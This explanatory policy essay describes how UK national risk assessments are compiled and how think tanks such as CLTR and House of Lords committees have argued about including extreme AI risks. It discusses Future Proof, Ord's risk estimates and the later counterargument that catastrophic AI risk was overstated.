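# How Parliaments and Campaigners Have Pressed for AI in National Risk Assessments

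## How a risk enters the UK's national assessment

A national risk assessment is a government's list of the gravest emergencies it thinks it should plan for, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The United Kingdom has a classified version for ministers and officials, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and a public version, the National Risk Register (NRR), first issued in 2008. The UK Government published the latest edition of the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. Typical entries include pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts.

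Since about 2020, researchers, think tanks and legislators in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia have tried to get extreme risks from artificial intelligence assessed in this way. An extreme risk is one of very severe harm on a national or global scale, usually thought unlikely in any one year. A recurring example in the AI debate is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain it. Much of the argument is about procedure. Once a risk is on the British list, a department has to own it, describe a bad case in enough detail to plan against, and defend its estimates to experts. An unlisted risk may still get attention, but it does not go through this process.

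### From proposal to owner

Government officials draw up candidate risks by consulting experts from UK departments, the devolved governments, the scientific community and the emergency professions, as the Cabinet Office explained in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The Cabinet Office coordinates the other departments, and its COBR Directorate, named after the briefing rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, has led on resilience since 2025. Because officials start these consultations, a body that wants to propose a risk needs to be among the people they consult, or to know someone who is.

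According to the methodology in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), a risk must threaten substantial damage at national level to the country's safety, security or critical systems to enter the assessment. Not every such risk is included, because officials choose a representative set that lets planners prepare for consequences many emergencies share, such as mass casualties, contaminated environments or interrupted services. A department can therefore reasonably reject a proposed risk if existing plans, such as those for a pandemic and a national power cut, already cover the harm it would cause. Adding another cause of the same harm may contribute little to planning, so whoever proposes the risk has to show that it would prepare planners for something the existing entries don't cover.

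A risk is more likely to enter the register if it has already happened somewhere. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) traces a new entry on "digital resilience failure" to the global IT outage of July 2024, and a new entry on cyber attacks against water infrastructure to reported attacks on the water sector. Officials also added lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to the entry on a national power outage. But a precedent is not strictly required, as the register has for some years included a nuclear miscalculation between other states, which nobody has yet had to respond to.

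Each accepted risk goes to a lead government department, which has day-to-day responsibility for the subject. That department identifies the danger, scores it and makes sure that plans exist for response and recovery. This puts the work where the expertise is, and it suits a risk like flooding, which falls clearly within one department's remit. It works less well for a danger that cuts across several departments, so the Cabinet Office takes on more of the work for catastrophic risks. In its update on reforms after the first report of the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described internal plans that divide the work on each catastrophic risk between the Cabinet Office and the lead department.

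### The reasonable worst-case scenario

Before scoring a risk, the department that owns it works with experts to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. The scenarios include specific details that planners can use. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. In the river flooding scenario, a flood lasts two weeks in a large urban area and leaves it without electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The Cabinet Office called the register a planning tool, not a prediction, when it announced the new edition in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*.

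The definition depends heavily on the word "reasonable" but puts no number on it. This does little harm for storms and floods, because drafters can use the historical record to estimate roughly the limit of what is plausible. Where there is no record, they have to use judgement, which has failed badly at least once. British officials had ranked a pandemic as a top-tier security risk for a decade before Covid-19, but they had planned for influenza and projected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease of the coronavirus kind. When peers debated the episode on 12 January 2023, the member opening the debate put the death toll at about 211,000 (House of Lords, 2023).

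That episode showed that getting a risk onto the list does not ensure that the country is ready for it. Pandemics were near the top of the list, but the country was still unprepared because planners worked from a scenario that described the wrong disease. In the 2023 edition, officials replaced the influenza-like pandemic with a generic one, and the Cabinet Office now says that planning covers all five routes of transmission.

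### Scoring likelihood and impact

Once the department has a scenario, it scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood score measures the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism or cyber attacks, on the reasoning that malicious threats change faster. The impact score measures the scale of the harm. The bands in the table are those of the 2023 and 2026 editions, and the third column gives the wording that British intelligence analysts use for the same chances. The two scales are independent and share rows only because they use the same numbers.

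| Score | Likelihood (chance within the window) | Intelligence analysts' wording | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | From "unlikely" up to "almost certain" | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" | Limited |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | "Remote chance" | Minor |

Because every risk on the list is fairly improbable, the likelihood scale deliberately gives three of its five scores to chances below 5% and the maximum score to anything above 25%. Officials therefore describe the 2026 pandemic scenario, at 5–25%, as a "high" likelihood, while an intelligence analyst would call the same chance "highly unlikely". Both terms are correct on their own scales, but a reader who sees only one of them will misunderstand what officials think.

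Departments estimate likelihood differently depending on the type of risk. For a hazard such as severe weather, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. For a malicious act, they combine assessments of the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability into one percentage. They also assess malicious risks over two years and hazards over five. An event with a one-in-300 chance in any given year has a chance of about 1.7% over five years, which scores 3, and about 0.7% over two years, which scores 2. Classing a risk as malicious can therefore lower its score by a point, even if its yearly likelihood is the same.

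Impact covers harm to seven things: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. The worst of these harms drives the overall score, so a risk can rank high without being severe in every respect.

One of the seven entries that officials added in 2026 covers a cyber attack against water infrastructure, which Muncaster (2026) summarised for the trade press in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. In this scenario, an attacker gets into the systems that operate a water company's equipment and releases destructive malware, and the company can no longer see or control what its plant is doing. A large population suffers major disruption to its water supply and wastewater services, and people are hurt or killed. Recovery could take several months. Officials put the likelihood of an attack this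 bad happening at least once in two years, the period used for malicious risks, at 5–25%, a score of 4. They rate the impact as "moderate", a score of 3, a band that runs to at most 200 deaths and 400 casualties, with costs reaching hundreds of millions of pounds.

The same register has an older entry for water infrastructure failure and loss of drinking water from other causes. Officials give it the same likelihood, but in 2026 they raised its impact to 5 (catastrophic) after further analysis indicated much more serious effects on essential services than they had expected. The two water-loss entries are two impact points apart because the drafters made different assumptions about the failure. The revision is a useful precedent for campaigners because it shows that further analysis can change a score.

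Over five years, any risk with a yearly chance below roughly one in 2,500 scores 1 for likelihood, even one a thousand times rarer. Impact scores stop at 5, so a disaster that killed a large part of the population would score the same as a national power outage. These limits matter little for everyday emergency planning but much more for the rarest and worst risks. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee complained that the process was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks.

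### Challenge and publication

Panels of specialists from government, industry, local bodies, charities and universities then review and challenge the scenarios and scores. Each panel has an independent chair, and the department that owns the risk remains responsible for the work. Officials say that hundreds of experts contributed to the full assessment they finished in autumn 2022, and that it drew on 25,000 pieces of data.

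The last step is publication. Until 2023, the public register followed the classified NSRA less closely. The 2023 edition was the first that officials based directly on the NSRA, with the same structure and method, and they said they had left things out only for specific reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, but officials still leave out some highly sensitive matters. A subject missing from the public register may therefore still be in the NSRA, which complicates every attempt to establish whether a campaign has worked.

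The government updates the register at what it calls appropriate intervals, so there is no fixed date to aim for. Officials also remove entries when they think the danger has passed. In the 2026 round, they removed the one on disruption to Russian gas supplies because the country had come to rely less on that gas.

### Acute and chronic risks

This whole process applies to acute risks. An acute risk is an event with a beginning and an end that calls for an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk gradually damages the economy, security or way of life over years. The official examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and, in the 2026 guide, the evolving impact of artificial intelligence.

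When the Lords committee reported in 2021, the NSRA listed around 130 risks, both chronic and acute, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber attacks and severe space weather among extreme risks faced by UK*. Officials then removed the chronic risks, arguing that emergency planners needed a document about events they might have to respond to. In 2023 they promised a separate process for chronic risks, and on 8 July 2025 they published its first result, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (CRA). The CRA covers 26 risks in seven themes, including security, technology and the economy.

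The duties that follow from a risk depend on whether the government classes it as acute or chronic. An acute risk has an owner who must write a worst-case scenario, score it on the common scale and plan the response. Local resilience forums, the partnerships of police, fire, health and council officials that prepare for emergencies in each area, work from the same assessment. The government deals with chronic risks by a different method and, as it said in 2023, through continuing policy and operational work. That may well suit a risk such as slow change in the labour market, but it is a poor fit for a danger that could build for years and then strike suddenly. In 2021 the peers had deliberately defined extreme risk widely enough to include evolving chronic risks as well as sudden shocks.

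The two lists are linked at every update of the NSRA and the register, when the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in those events and make them worse. The department responsible for a cyber attack entry, for example, has to consider how AI affects cyber attacks. This duty covers AI only as a factor in emergencies that officials already recognise. It does not make anyone responsible for writing a scenario for an emergency that AI itself would create.

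### What a select committee can do

Parliament examines this system mainly through select committees, which are groups of MPs or peers who investigate a subject, publish a report and expect the government to reply in writing. Committees can invite evidence from anyone and question ministers and officials in public, but they cannot add a risk to the register, change a score or make a department write a scenario. Ministers may reject all their recommendations.

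The Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning, set up in October 2020, was about as involved in the national assessment as a committee can be. It called for evidence on 23 December and received 99 written submissions. It heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, some of whom spoke about AI, one of its case studies. It also obtained a version of the NSRA marked "Official-Sensitive", which most outsiders never see. Members used it to check their conclusions but kept its contents out of their report. They met the responsible minister twice in private to suggest amendments to the assessment.

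In findings published in December 2021, House of Lords members concluded that the NSRA was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it, and that the government resorted to secrecy too readily. Officials were already carrying out what they later called the most substantial review of the NSRA since it began, and they wrote in the 2023 register that the Lords inquiry had informed it. Some of the changes that followed, such as the longer window for non-malicious risks and the more open register, matched complaints the peers had made. It is hard to tell which would have happened anyway, because engineers were reviewing the method at the same time and the pandemic had embarrassed the same officials. The peers also objected to the neglect of chronic risks, with more mixed results. Officials gave these risks their own process, but removed them from the one that generates emergency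 plans.

A second Lords committee has since examined similar questions, but it reported after the new register came out, so its recommendations can affect only a later edition. The House appointed its National Resilience Committee on 27 January 2026, and the committee called for written evidence in March, according to a submission from the Hazards Forum (2026), an outside body. The committee's calendar in the House of Lords' *Upcoming events* lists its session with the security minister and the Director of COBR on 16 July, two days after the register's release. The committee's report followed on 16 November. Raj (2026), in *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, listed its main proposals, including a Cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience and a legal duty on organisations to run stress tests. The Cabinet Office initially said that the government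 would review the recommendations, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*.

### Where an outsider can get in

The most direct way to influence an entry is to take part when officials write or review it. Departments consult academics and practitioners on the scenarios, and the expert panels include people from charities and industry. Participation is by invitation, however, and officials tend to invite people whose expertise they already recognise. A think tank without a standing relationship with the lead department may not hear that a review is under way. Unprompted evidence can still help a department that has to justify its numbers to a panel, particularly if it comes in the form the department needs, with a concrete event, a window of two or five years, and estimates of deaths and costs.

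A second approach is to go through the owners of risks already on the list. They have to account for chronic risks at each update, so a researcher with evidence on how AI changes a particular attack or accident can send it to a specific official who has a procedural reason to read it. This requires much less of government than a new entry would, but it also achieves less, for the reason given above.

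Some outsiders have worked on how the assessment is made rather than which risks it contains. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* examined how the NSRA is put together and proposed improvements, and the government credits the Academy with providing external challenge during the review that led to the 2023 changes. Changes to the method affect every entry, so longer assessment periods or better treatment of rare catastrophes would help an AI scenario without anyone having to argue about AI. But such reviews are rare, and a campaign group would struggle to match the Academy's standing with officials.

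Parliament is the most open route. Anyone can answer a committee's call for evidence, and if a submission persuades the members, they may turn it into a recommendation that a minister is expected to answer. MPs can also raise anything they think is missing when the government makes its Annual Resilience Statement to Parliament. The law is another route. In 2026 the Cabinet Office opened a call for views on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which sets the national framework for responding to crises. However, it described the Act as broadly fit for purpose and the consultation as part of a regular duty to review it.

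## The case made in Future Proof for assessing extreme risks

In 2021 a small group of researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and London sent evidence to the Lords inquiry, answered the Cabinet Office's consultation on a new resilience strategy and published their own plan. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) recommended what ministers should do about extreme risks over the following twelve months and gave costs for much of it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank that works on extreme risks, released the report on 2 June, when the government was preparing an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a Comprehensive Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets.

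Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, in 2020. Angus Mercer ran CLTR and had been a policy adviser at the Department for International Development. Sophie Dannreuther, CLTR's director, had worked as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Their eight co-authors contributed the specialist sections. Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, Jade Leung of the AI company OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of Oxford covered AI, while Sam Hilton, a Cambridge research affiliate, covered risk management.

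The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says its founders set up the think tank because immediate political issues constantly pull policymakers away from long-term problems. It offers officials independent expertise and concrete policy steps, and compares its work to selling an insurance policy.

### What the authors thought was going wrong

Ord and colleagues thought that British officials were fairly good at identifying risks, compared with other countries, but much weaker at dealing with extreme ones. They colour-coded each policy area by the attention it already received: green for extensive, amber for limited and red for almost none. Biosecurity fell between amber and red, AI and risk management were amber, and research funding fell between green and amber. The ratings were their own comparative judgements, and they gave no scoring method.

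Future Proof rated AI amber, a fairly mild verdict. It credited ministers with setting up an Office for AI and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and with publishing guidance on AI ethics and safety. But it objected that policymakers talked mainly about bias, transparency and accountability, and spent very little on the wider range of dangers that safety researchers had raised.

Future Proof also criticised the UK's National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), whose method officials were reviewing at the time. It argued that officials tended to leave out future risks and low-probability ones, and that they defined the reasonable worst-case scenario so unclearly that decision makers could misread it. It also called for a proper assessment of vulnerability, meaning how well existing plans and crisis teams would cope if the event happened. Its main example was the planning failure before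 Covid-19. It added that the national pandemic influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown, and that nobody at the centre of government had the job of noticing such gaps.

*Three lines of defence*, Ord's written evidence to the Lords inquiry in January 2021, gives a less familiar example. Officials added volcanic ash to the national assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011 had disrupted the country, although records going back to the 1700s showed that such an event was likely. If officials overlooked a hazard with centuries of evidence until it struck, they are unlikely to list an AI hazard that has no history.

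The diagnosis rests on less independent evidence than the number of documents suggests. Ord took his account of the NSRA's faults from a Cambridge paper by Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who had interviewed civil servants, and Hilton then wrote the matching section of *Future Proof*. The Future of Humanity Institute, which supported the report, simplified the finding in its launch statement, saying that extreme risks tended to be excluded from government assessments. That was a fairer description of AI than of pandemics, which officials had listed but misjudged.

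### The one-in-six estimate

*Future Proof* uses "extreme risks" for threats with global reach, and divides them into two kinds. A global catastrophic risk could cause great loss of life across the world, and many researchers set the threshold at a tenth of the human population. An existential risk could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The report's best-known number is Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which does not include other global catastrophes.

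The figure comes from *The Precipice*, and Ord gave the breakdown in his written evidence. He called the numbers "rough personal estimates" and added that other experts would differ. They are judgements, since there is no record from which to calculate the frequency of human extinction. The table lists some of them and converts them to the five-year window and the likelihood scores that the register has used since 2023. The conversion makes the simplifying assumption that the danger is spread evenly over the century, though any danger from AI would presumably change as the systems became more capable.

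| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Chance over five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.17% | 1 |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | 0.17% | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 | 0.9% | 2 |

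Even on Ord's high estimates, an AI catastrophe would get the second-lowest likelihood score, and an engineered pandemic would share the lowest score with a natural one he thinks hundreds of times less likely. This supports Future Proof's criticism of how the method treats rare disasters. The scores also depend heavily on what is being estimated. Ord's one in 1,000 is his estimate of the chance that nuclear war ends humanity's prospects, but the chance of any nuclear war is much higher on some models.

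AI makes up more than half of Ord's total, so anyone who doubts his AI estimate will also doubt the total. But if the AI figure were a tenth of Ord's and the others were unchanged, the combined risk would still be about one in ten. To dismiss the total, a sceptic would also have to reject the estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks.

The other number used in the case for assessing AI risk is weaker evidence. Future Proof reported that hundreds of scientists, asked when AI would reach general human-level intelligence, gave a median answer of 2040. It did not name the survey, and a forecast of when a technology will arrive does not show how dangerous it will be. Future Proof presented human-level AI as an extreme risk only if its objectives differed from those of humans, and it gave no probability for that.

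Public discussion of the estimate tended to leave out the caveats. The Future of Humanity Institute's statement quoted Ord comparing the odds to Russian roulette. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* repeated the comparison that week and said the report should be required reading for leaders. It credited the estimate to Ord but omitted his warning about how rough the numbers were.

The economic argument in *Future Proof* hardly depends on its estimate of extreme risk, so readers can dispute that estimate and still accept the argument. The report puts the cost of Covid-19 to the British state at over £300 billion in 2020 alone, based on the change in official deficit forecasts. Its main reform of risk management would cost £8.3 million a year, and would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another shock that size by about one in 36,000. A sceptic can fairly ask whether a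 new office would reduce the danger at all, and *Future Proof* offers little evidence that it would. It points out that the model is standard practice in industry, and its closest government example is Switzerland, where an independent institute offers a separate view of national risks.

### What they asked for on AI

Future Proof sorted the dangers from AI into misuse, such as faked video for political disruption; accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways; and structural harms, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies and states. According to the report, even the systems of 2021 could contribute to extreme risks if they were widely deployed. Officials would now class most of the structural harms as chronic risks.

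Future Proof made five requests under the heading of AI. It asked the government to build its own capacity to track progress in AI and the effects on society, at £600,000 a year, so that it would not always be reacting late. It also asked the government to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service for £1.5 million a year, through a scheme modelled on TechCongress, which places technologists in the United States Congress. According to Ord's written evidence, the tracking body would have employed only six people.

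Future Proof also made two requests about defence. It asked the UK to make a credible commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders order and direct the use of nuclear weapons, and to promote the same rule abroad. It argued that, given the history of near misses, automating these systems would be dangerous and would not bring proportionate benefits. It also asked the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which required such a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon in development would meet that requirement, so British officials could not usefully discuss the subject with other governments.

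The remaining request was to test computer and AI systems from development to retirement, at £200,000 a year. Testers would try to break into the systems and would need incentives to find problems. Elsewhere, Future Proof proposed a Defence Software Safety Authority, at £5 million a year, to regulate military systems that use AI.

By far the largest sum was for research. Future Proof proposed £35 million a year for a pool of computing power, free to academics working on beneficial uses of AI or on its safety, because the most advanced work had become too expensive for universities. It also called for more public money for research on four technical problems. Alignment means getting a system to learn the goals people intend. Robustness means it still behaves well in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Interpretability means people can inspect its inner workings. Assurance means having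 good grounds for confidence in a system before anyone relies on it where the stakes are high.

### The three lines of defence

Future Proof borrowed its model of risk management from industry, particularly finance. In this model, the people who run a business manage its risks from day to day. A separate risk office, under a chief risk officer, checks that they do it properly. Independent auditors then examine both. Ord's written evidence adapted this model to Whitehall in some detail.

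Departments would keep ownership of risks, and ministers would remain answerable for them. Ord proposed eight Risk Ownership Units of two to six civil servants each, for subjects that included biological security, extreme climate change and the electrical grid. An AI Risk Unit in the business department would have a head, an official to deal with the central risk office and another to deal with the rest of the department, and would cost about £260,000 a year. Ord insisted that the units belong fully to their departments, because officials tend to treat a unit that belongs to the centre as somebody else's concern.

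A new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks would take over responsibility for the NSRA, check that departments' plans were adequate and hold departments to account when they were not. The adviser's office would have eleven people, including the adviser. By June the title had become Chief Risk Officer, with power to assign risks to ministers. That power matters for a danger like AI, which may otherwise belong to no single department. The officer would also rate the country's vulnerability to each risk alongside its severity, considering the strength of existing safeguards and how fast the event would unfold.

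A National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government and with thirteen staff, would act as auditor. It would make its own assessments of extreme risks, look for flaws in departments' plans, and identify risks for which no Secretary of State was clearly responsible. *Future Proof* added that the institute should answer to Parliament, publish a major report alongside each NSRA, and be funded by an endowment so that ministers could not cut its budget. Its experts would need security clearance to read the classified assessment they were auditing.

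If researchers warned of AI systems behaving unpredictably in power grid control rooms, AI officials and energy officials might each assume, under the existing arrangements, that the other was dealing with it. Under Ord's model, the overseer would name an owner and ask for a plan, and the institute could later test that plan and tell Parliament if it was poor. The model does not oblige ministers to fund a fix.

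The structure would have cost £4.12 million a year. Ord added £4.14 million for the first projects, more than half of it for AI, which brought the total to £8.26 million.

Future Proof acknowledged that the new bodies might become cut off from the rest of government. It replied that the gap was in accountability more than coordination, and that without a single responsible officer, risk management always gave way to the "tyranny of the urgent". It considered a cheaper option, giving the audit role to the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, but thought the office lacked expertise in extreme risks. To keep the parts working together, it proposed an oversight committee to which the risk officer would report, chaired by either the head of the institute or a parliamentarian. If the head of the institute took the chair, the chief auditor would also supervise the person under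 audit, which would blur the separation the model depends on. Appointing a parliamentarian would avoid this problem.

A harder objection is that a focus on extreme risks could draw attention away from everyday emergencies. Floods and power cuts happen, voters notice them, and the officials who handle them have limited time. Ord wanted the new adviser to cover the whole range of government risk but to be motivated mainly by extreme risks "rather than short-term emergencies". An emergency planner could reasonably see that as a threat to work that was going well, since *Future Proof* said that departments managed ordinary risks quite effectively. Part of the answer was that the sums were tiny compared with any spending review. Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's joint committee on national security, wrote in an endorsement that many of the changes would cost no more than a rounding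 error. *Future Proof* also proposed units that would cover extreme and non-extreme risks together. Neither reply deals with the limited attention of ministers and senior officials.

Future Proof also proposed a permanent red team, a group that tests plans by attacking them, which would cost £800,000 a year and run exercises on events such as the loss of a major cloud provider. It called for a full evaluation of how to make the electrical grid more resilient. It also asked the Treasury to lower its discount rate, the annual percentage by which it marks down future costs and benefits when comparing policies. At the standard 3.5%, £100 of harm avoided thirty years from now counts for about £36 today, which makes preventing distant disasters look like poor value. Internationally, it proposed spending targets for extreme risks, like NATO's for defence, and a treaty on risks to the future of humanity.

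### An entry for AI, or a better system

*Future Proof* calls for changes to how the NSRA treats all extreme risks, and for people to own, oversee and audit those risks. It does not ask for AI to be added to the register, or discuss the alternative of proposing an AI scenario and pressing for its inclusion, though that approach has considerable merit.

An entry for AI would have required less of the government than reforming the whole system, and it would have been much more definite. It needs no new institution, and officials already understand the duties it brings. Campaigners can also see whether they have succeeded, at least in the public register. Ministers can adopt system-wide reform in parts, and the parts they choose may do nothing for AI. The full model also needed a Prime Minister willing to reorganise part of Whitehall and a Cabinet Secretary willing to defend the result.

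An AI entry would have fared badly under the 2021 rules. Officials looked only two years ahead, and a department asked for the worst plausible AI event before 2023 would probably have described something modest that existing plans for cyber attacks already covered. A weak entry could have done harm by officially establishing AI as a minor risk. Reforming the rules would have changed how both AI and engineered pandemics were assessed, without anyone having to win an argument about future machines. It could also cover human-made risks that nobody has foreseen, to which Ord gives a one in thirty chance and which by definition cannot have their own entry.

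Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021), at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the Cabinet Office a further reason to distrust lists of risks. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, they argued that sorting dangers by their source misses how they combine, since several hazards that are not catastrophic alone can interact to produce a catastrophe. They recommended also asking which critical systems would fail, how the damage would spread and why prevention had not worked. The analysis is persuasive, but these questions are harder to turn into a job for a particular official.

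The main risk in asking for reform was that officials would agree with the aim but pursue it in a way that left AI outside emergency planning. In 2025 the UK Government produced a longer-term assessment in parallel with the register, and in February 2026 a Cabinet Office minister described AI as a chronic risk in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Future Proof* was published in 2021, before either of these developments.

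### How the requests changed after 2021

The Cambridge submission, dated 27 September 2021, responded to an argument in the Cabinet Office's call for evidence. The Cabinet Office had recognised existential risks as a category, but suggested that it might "not be practicable for Government to plan for" statistically unlikely ones. It expected bodies such as the two university institutes to monitor these risks instead.

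Maas and colleagues answered that rarity alone does not justify ignoring a risk, since the American and European space agencies plan for asteroid strikes with perhaps a one-in-a-million chance this century. They also disputed that the other risks were so rare. One set of models put the yearly likelihood of nuclear war as high as 1.17%, which would give a child born now a nearly 60% chance of living through one. That is a high estimate, from the top of a modelled range, but lower yearly risks also add up over a lifetime. Maas and colleagues conceded that some events, such as exploding stars, are too rare to plan for. On the monitoring role, they asked what officials would do if the institutes reported that a risk had suddenly grown. A warning has little value unless someone in government is responsible for acting on it.

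On AI, they repeated most of the requests in *Future Proof* and expanded the one on tracking. They said government should measure what deployed systems do and what harm they cause, follow research through benchmarks and publication data, and own the core data even when outside experts collected it. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would know far more than officials, who would be taken by surprise and legislate in a hurry. They also wanted companies to be able to prove claims about the safety of their systems through outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, and shared incident reports.

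By then Ord and Mercer had some grounds for optimism. The Prime Minister had quoted Ord at the United Nations on 22 September. In its National AI Strategy, published the same day, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of advanced AI not aligned with human aims. In 2022 Ord and Mercer joined Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in writing the centre's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which asked for an NSRA that looked well beyond two years and for a single point of accountability in government. They could now cite the Lords committee, which had heard their case and had also called for a Government Chief Risk Officer.

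The 2022 version was more modest. It dropped the eight new units and said only that some departments would need extra support and expertise. It also explained the risk officer's role more carefully. The officer would not need to know about AI or viruses, any more than a conductor needs to play every instrument. The 2022 version asked for little new on AI, mainly better tracking and more technical staff.

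Another objection, based on the overlap between these documents, is that a few like-minded people were presenting one opinion in several forms. Mercer and Dannreuther were research affiliates of the Cambridge centre. Two *Future Proof* contributors, Leung and Cassidy Nelson, sat on CLTR's board, and two others, Whittlestone and Haydn Belfield, helped write the Cambridge submission. Some of the outside endorsements also came from people with ties to the Cambridge centre, which Lord Rees had co-founded and where Lord Browne was a visiting researcher. An official who received three papers from this group was therefore getting something closer to one expert view.

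Ord told the Lords committee that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, that he had identified three potential sources, and that about twenty experts had expressed interest in working in the new bodies. He offered this as a saving to the taxpayer, but it strengthened the objection, because the people who proposed the auditor might help to choose its staff and donors. That is awkward for a body meant to be independent. The endowment and accountability to Parliament would have reduced the problem, depending on who provided the endowment.

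Neither Ord's evidence nor *Future Proof* answers this objection directly. CLTR describes itself as independent and non-partisan, and says it draws on private-sector risk management, civil service reform and several academic fields. It also acknowledges taking some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited resources, namely its preference for problems that are important, neglected and solvable. The description names no donors. None of this makes the arguments wrong, and a new field will always have few specialists. Still, the better test of the proposals was whether people outside the circle reached similar conclusions, as the Lords committee did on the risk officer.

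From 2023 CLTR's published work on AI turned towards the practical side of emergencies. It worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on a guide for policymakers, CETaS's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023). In 2024 CLTR called for a national system for reporting AI incidents. The technology department had no clear view of harms such as misuse of AI systems or failures in public services, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*. The proposed system would also investigate incidents and coordinate the response to major ones where speed was critical, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. The proposal was a more usable version of the 2021 tracking request. A record of real incidents would also give officials the precedents that AI had lacked.

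This case reflected doubts about how far prevention could work. The essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* endorses a position it attributes to Whittlestone and Tommy Shaffer of CLTR, who accept that AI models "could be widely proliferated within a few years". If that happened, controls on developers would not be enough, and government would need to be ready for failures.

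CLTR's report of 25 September 2025 examined what government could do once such a failure had begun. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarised the report's central finding, that ministers lacked the legal powers to intervene in an AI crisis and that existing safeguards relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. The three lines of defence had not addressed this. A chief risk officer could have made a department write a plan for an AI emergency, but the plan would be of limited use if ministers could not order a company to act on it.

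CLTR focused on a single hazard in *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, which Longterm Wiki's copy of the think tank's publications list dates to 3 February 2026. The list also gives CLTR's current areas of work, which include government coordination in response to AI incidents, regulation of the most advanced systems and the chronic harms of AI to society.

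## The claim that catastrophic AI risk was overstated

Parliament's most developed case against giving priority to extreme AI risk came from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which heard from 41 expert witnesses on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, considered the next three years. It concluded that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated".

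Three months earlier, the government had hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The peers commended the summit but objected to how much attention the government was giving AI safety. They wanted a more positive account of what AI could do for the economy.

### Three sizes of danger

Peers compared the dangers using the impact scale from the 2023 National Risk Register. They said they had applied it approximately, and they put existential risk in a separate category above the top of the scale. They also noted that AI might count as both a chronic and an acute risk. Officials have since mostly treated it as chronic.

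| Danger | Scale of harm | The committee's judgement | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risks | Minor to moderate, so at most 200 deaths | The most immediate concern over three years | Faster expansion of existing defences |
| Catastrophic risks | More than 1,000 UK deaths, or tens of billions of pounds in damage | Not likely within three years, but possible | A published assessment, warning indicators and mandatory tests |
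| Existential risks | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten | Monitoring that does not distract from other work |

The near-term risks were cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation. In each case, peers expected language models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper. Lyric Jain, who runs a counter-disinformation company, told them that Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000. He also said the models' safeguards stopped only 15% of requests for disinformation.

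For each of these four risks, the committee sketched a "reasonable worst case scenario", as officials do for the national assessment. In the election scenario, foreign states and other groups undermined confidence in a national vote, and a long disagreement over the result followed.

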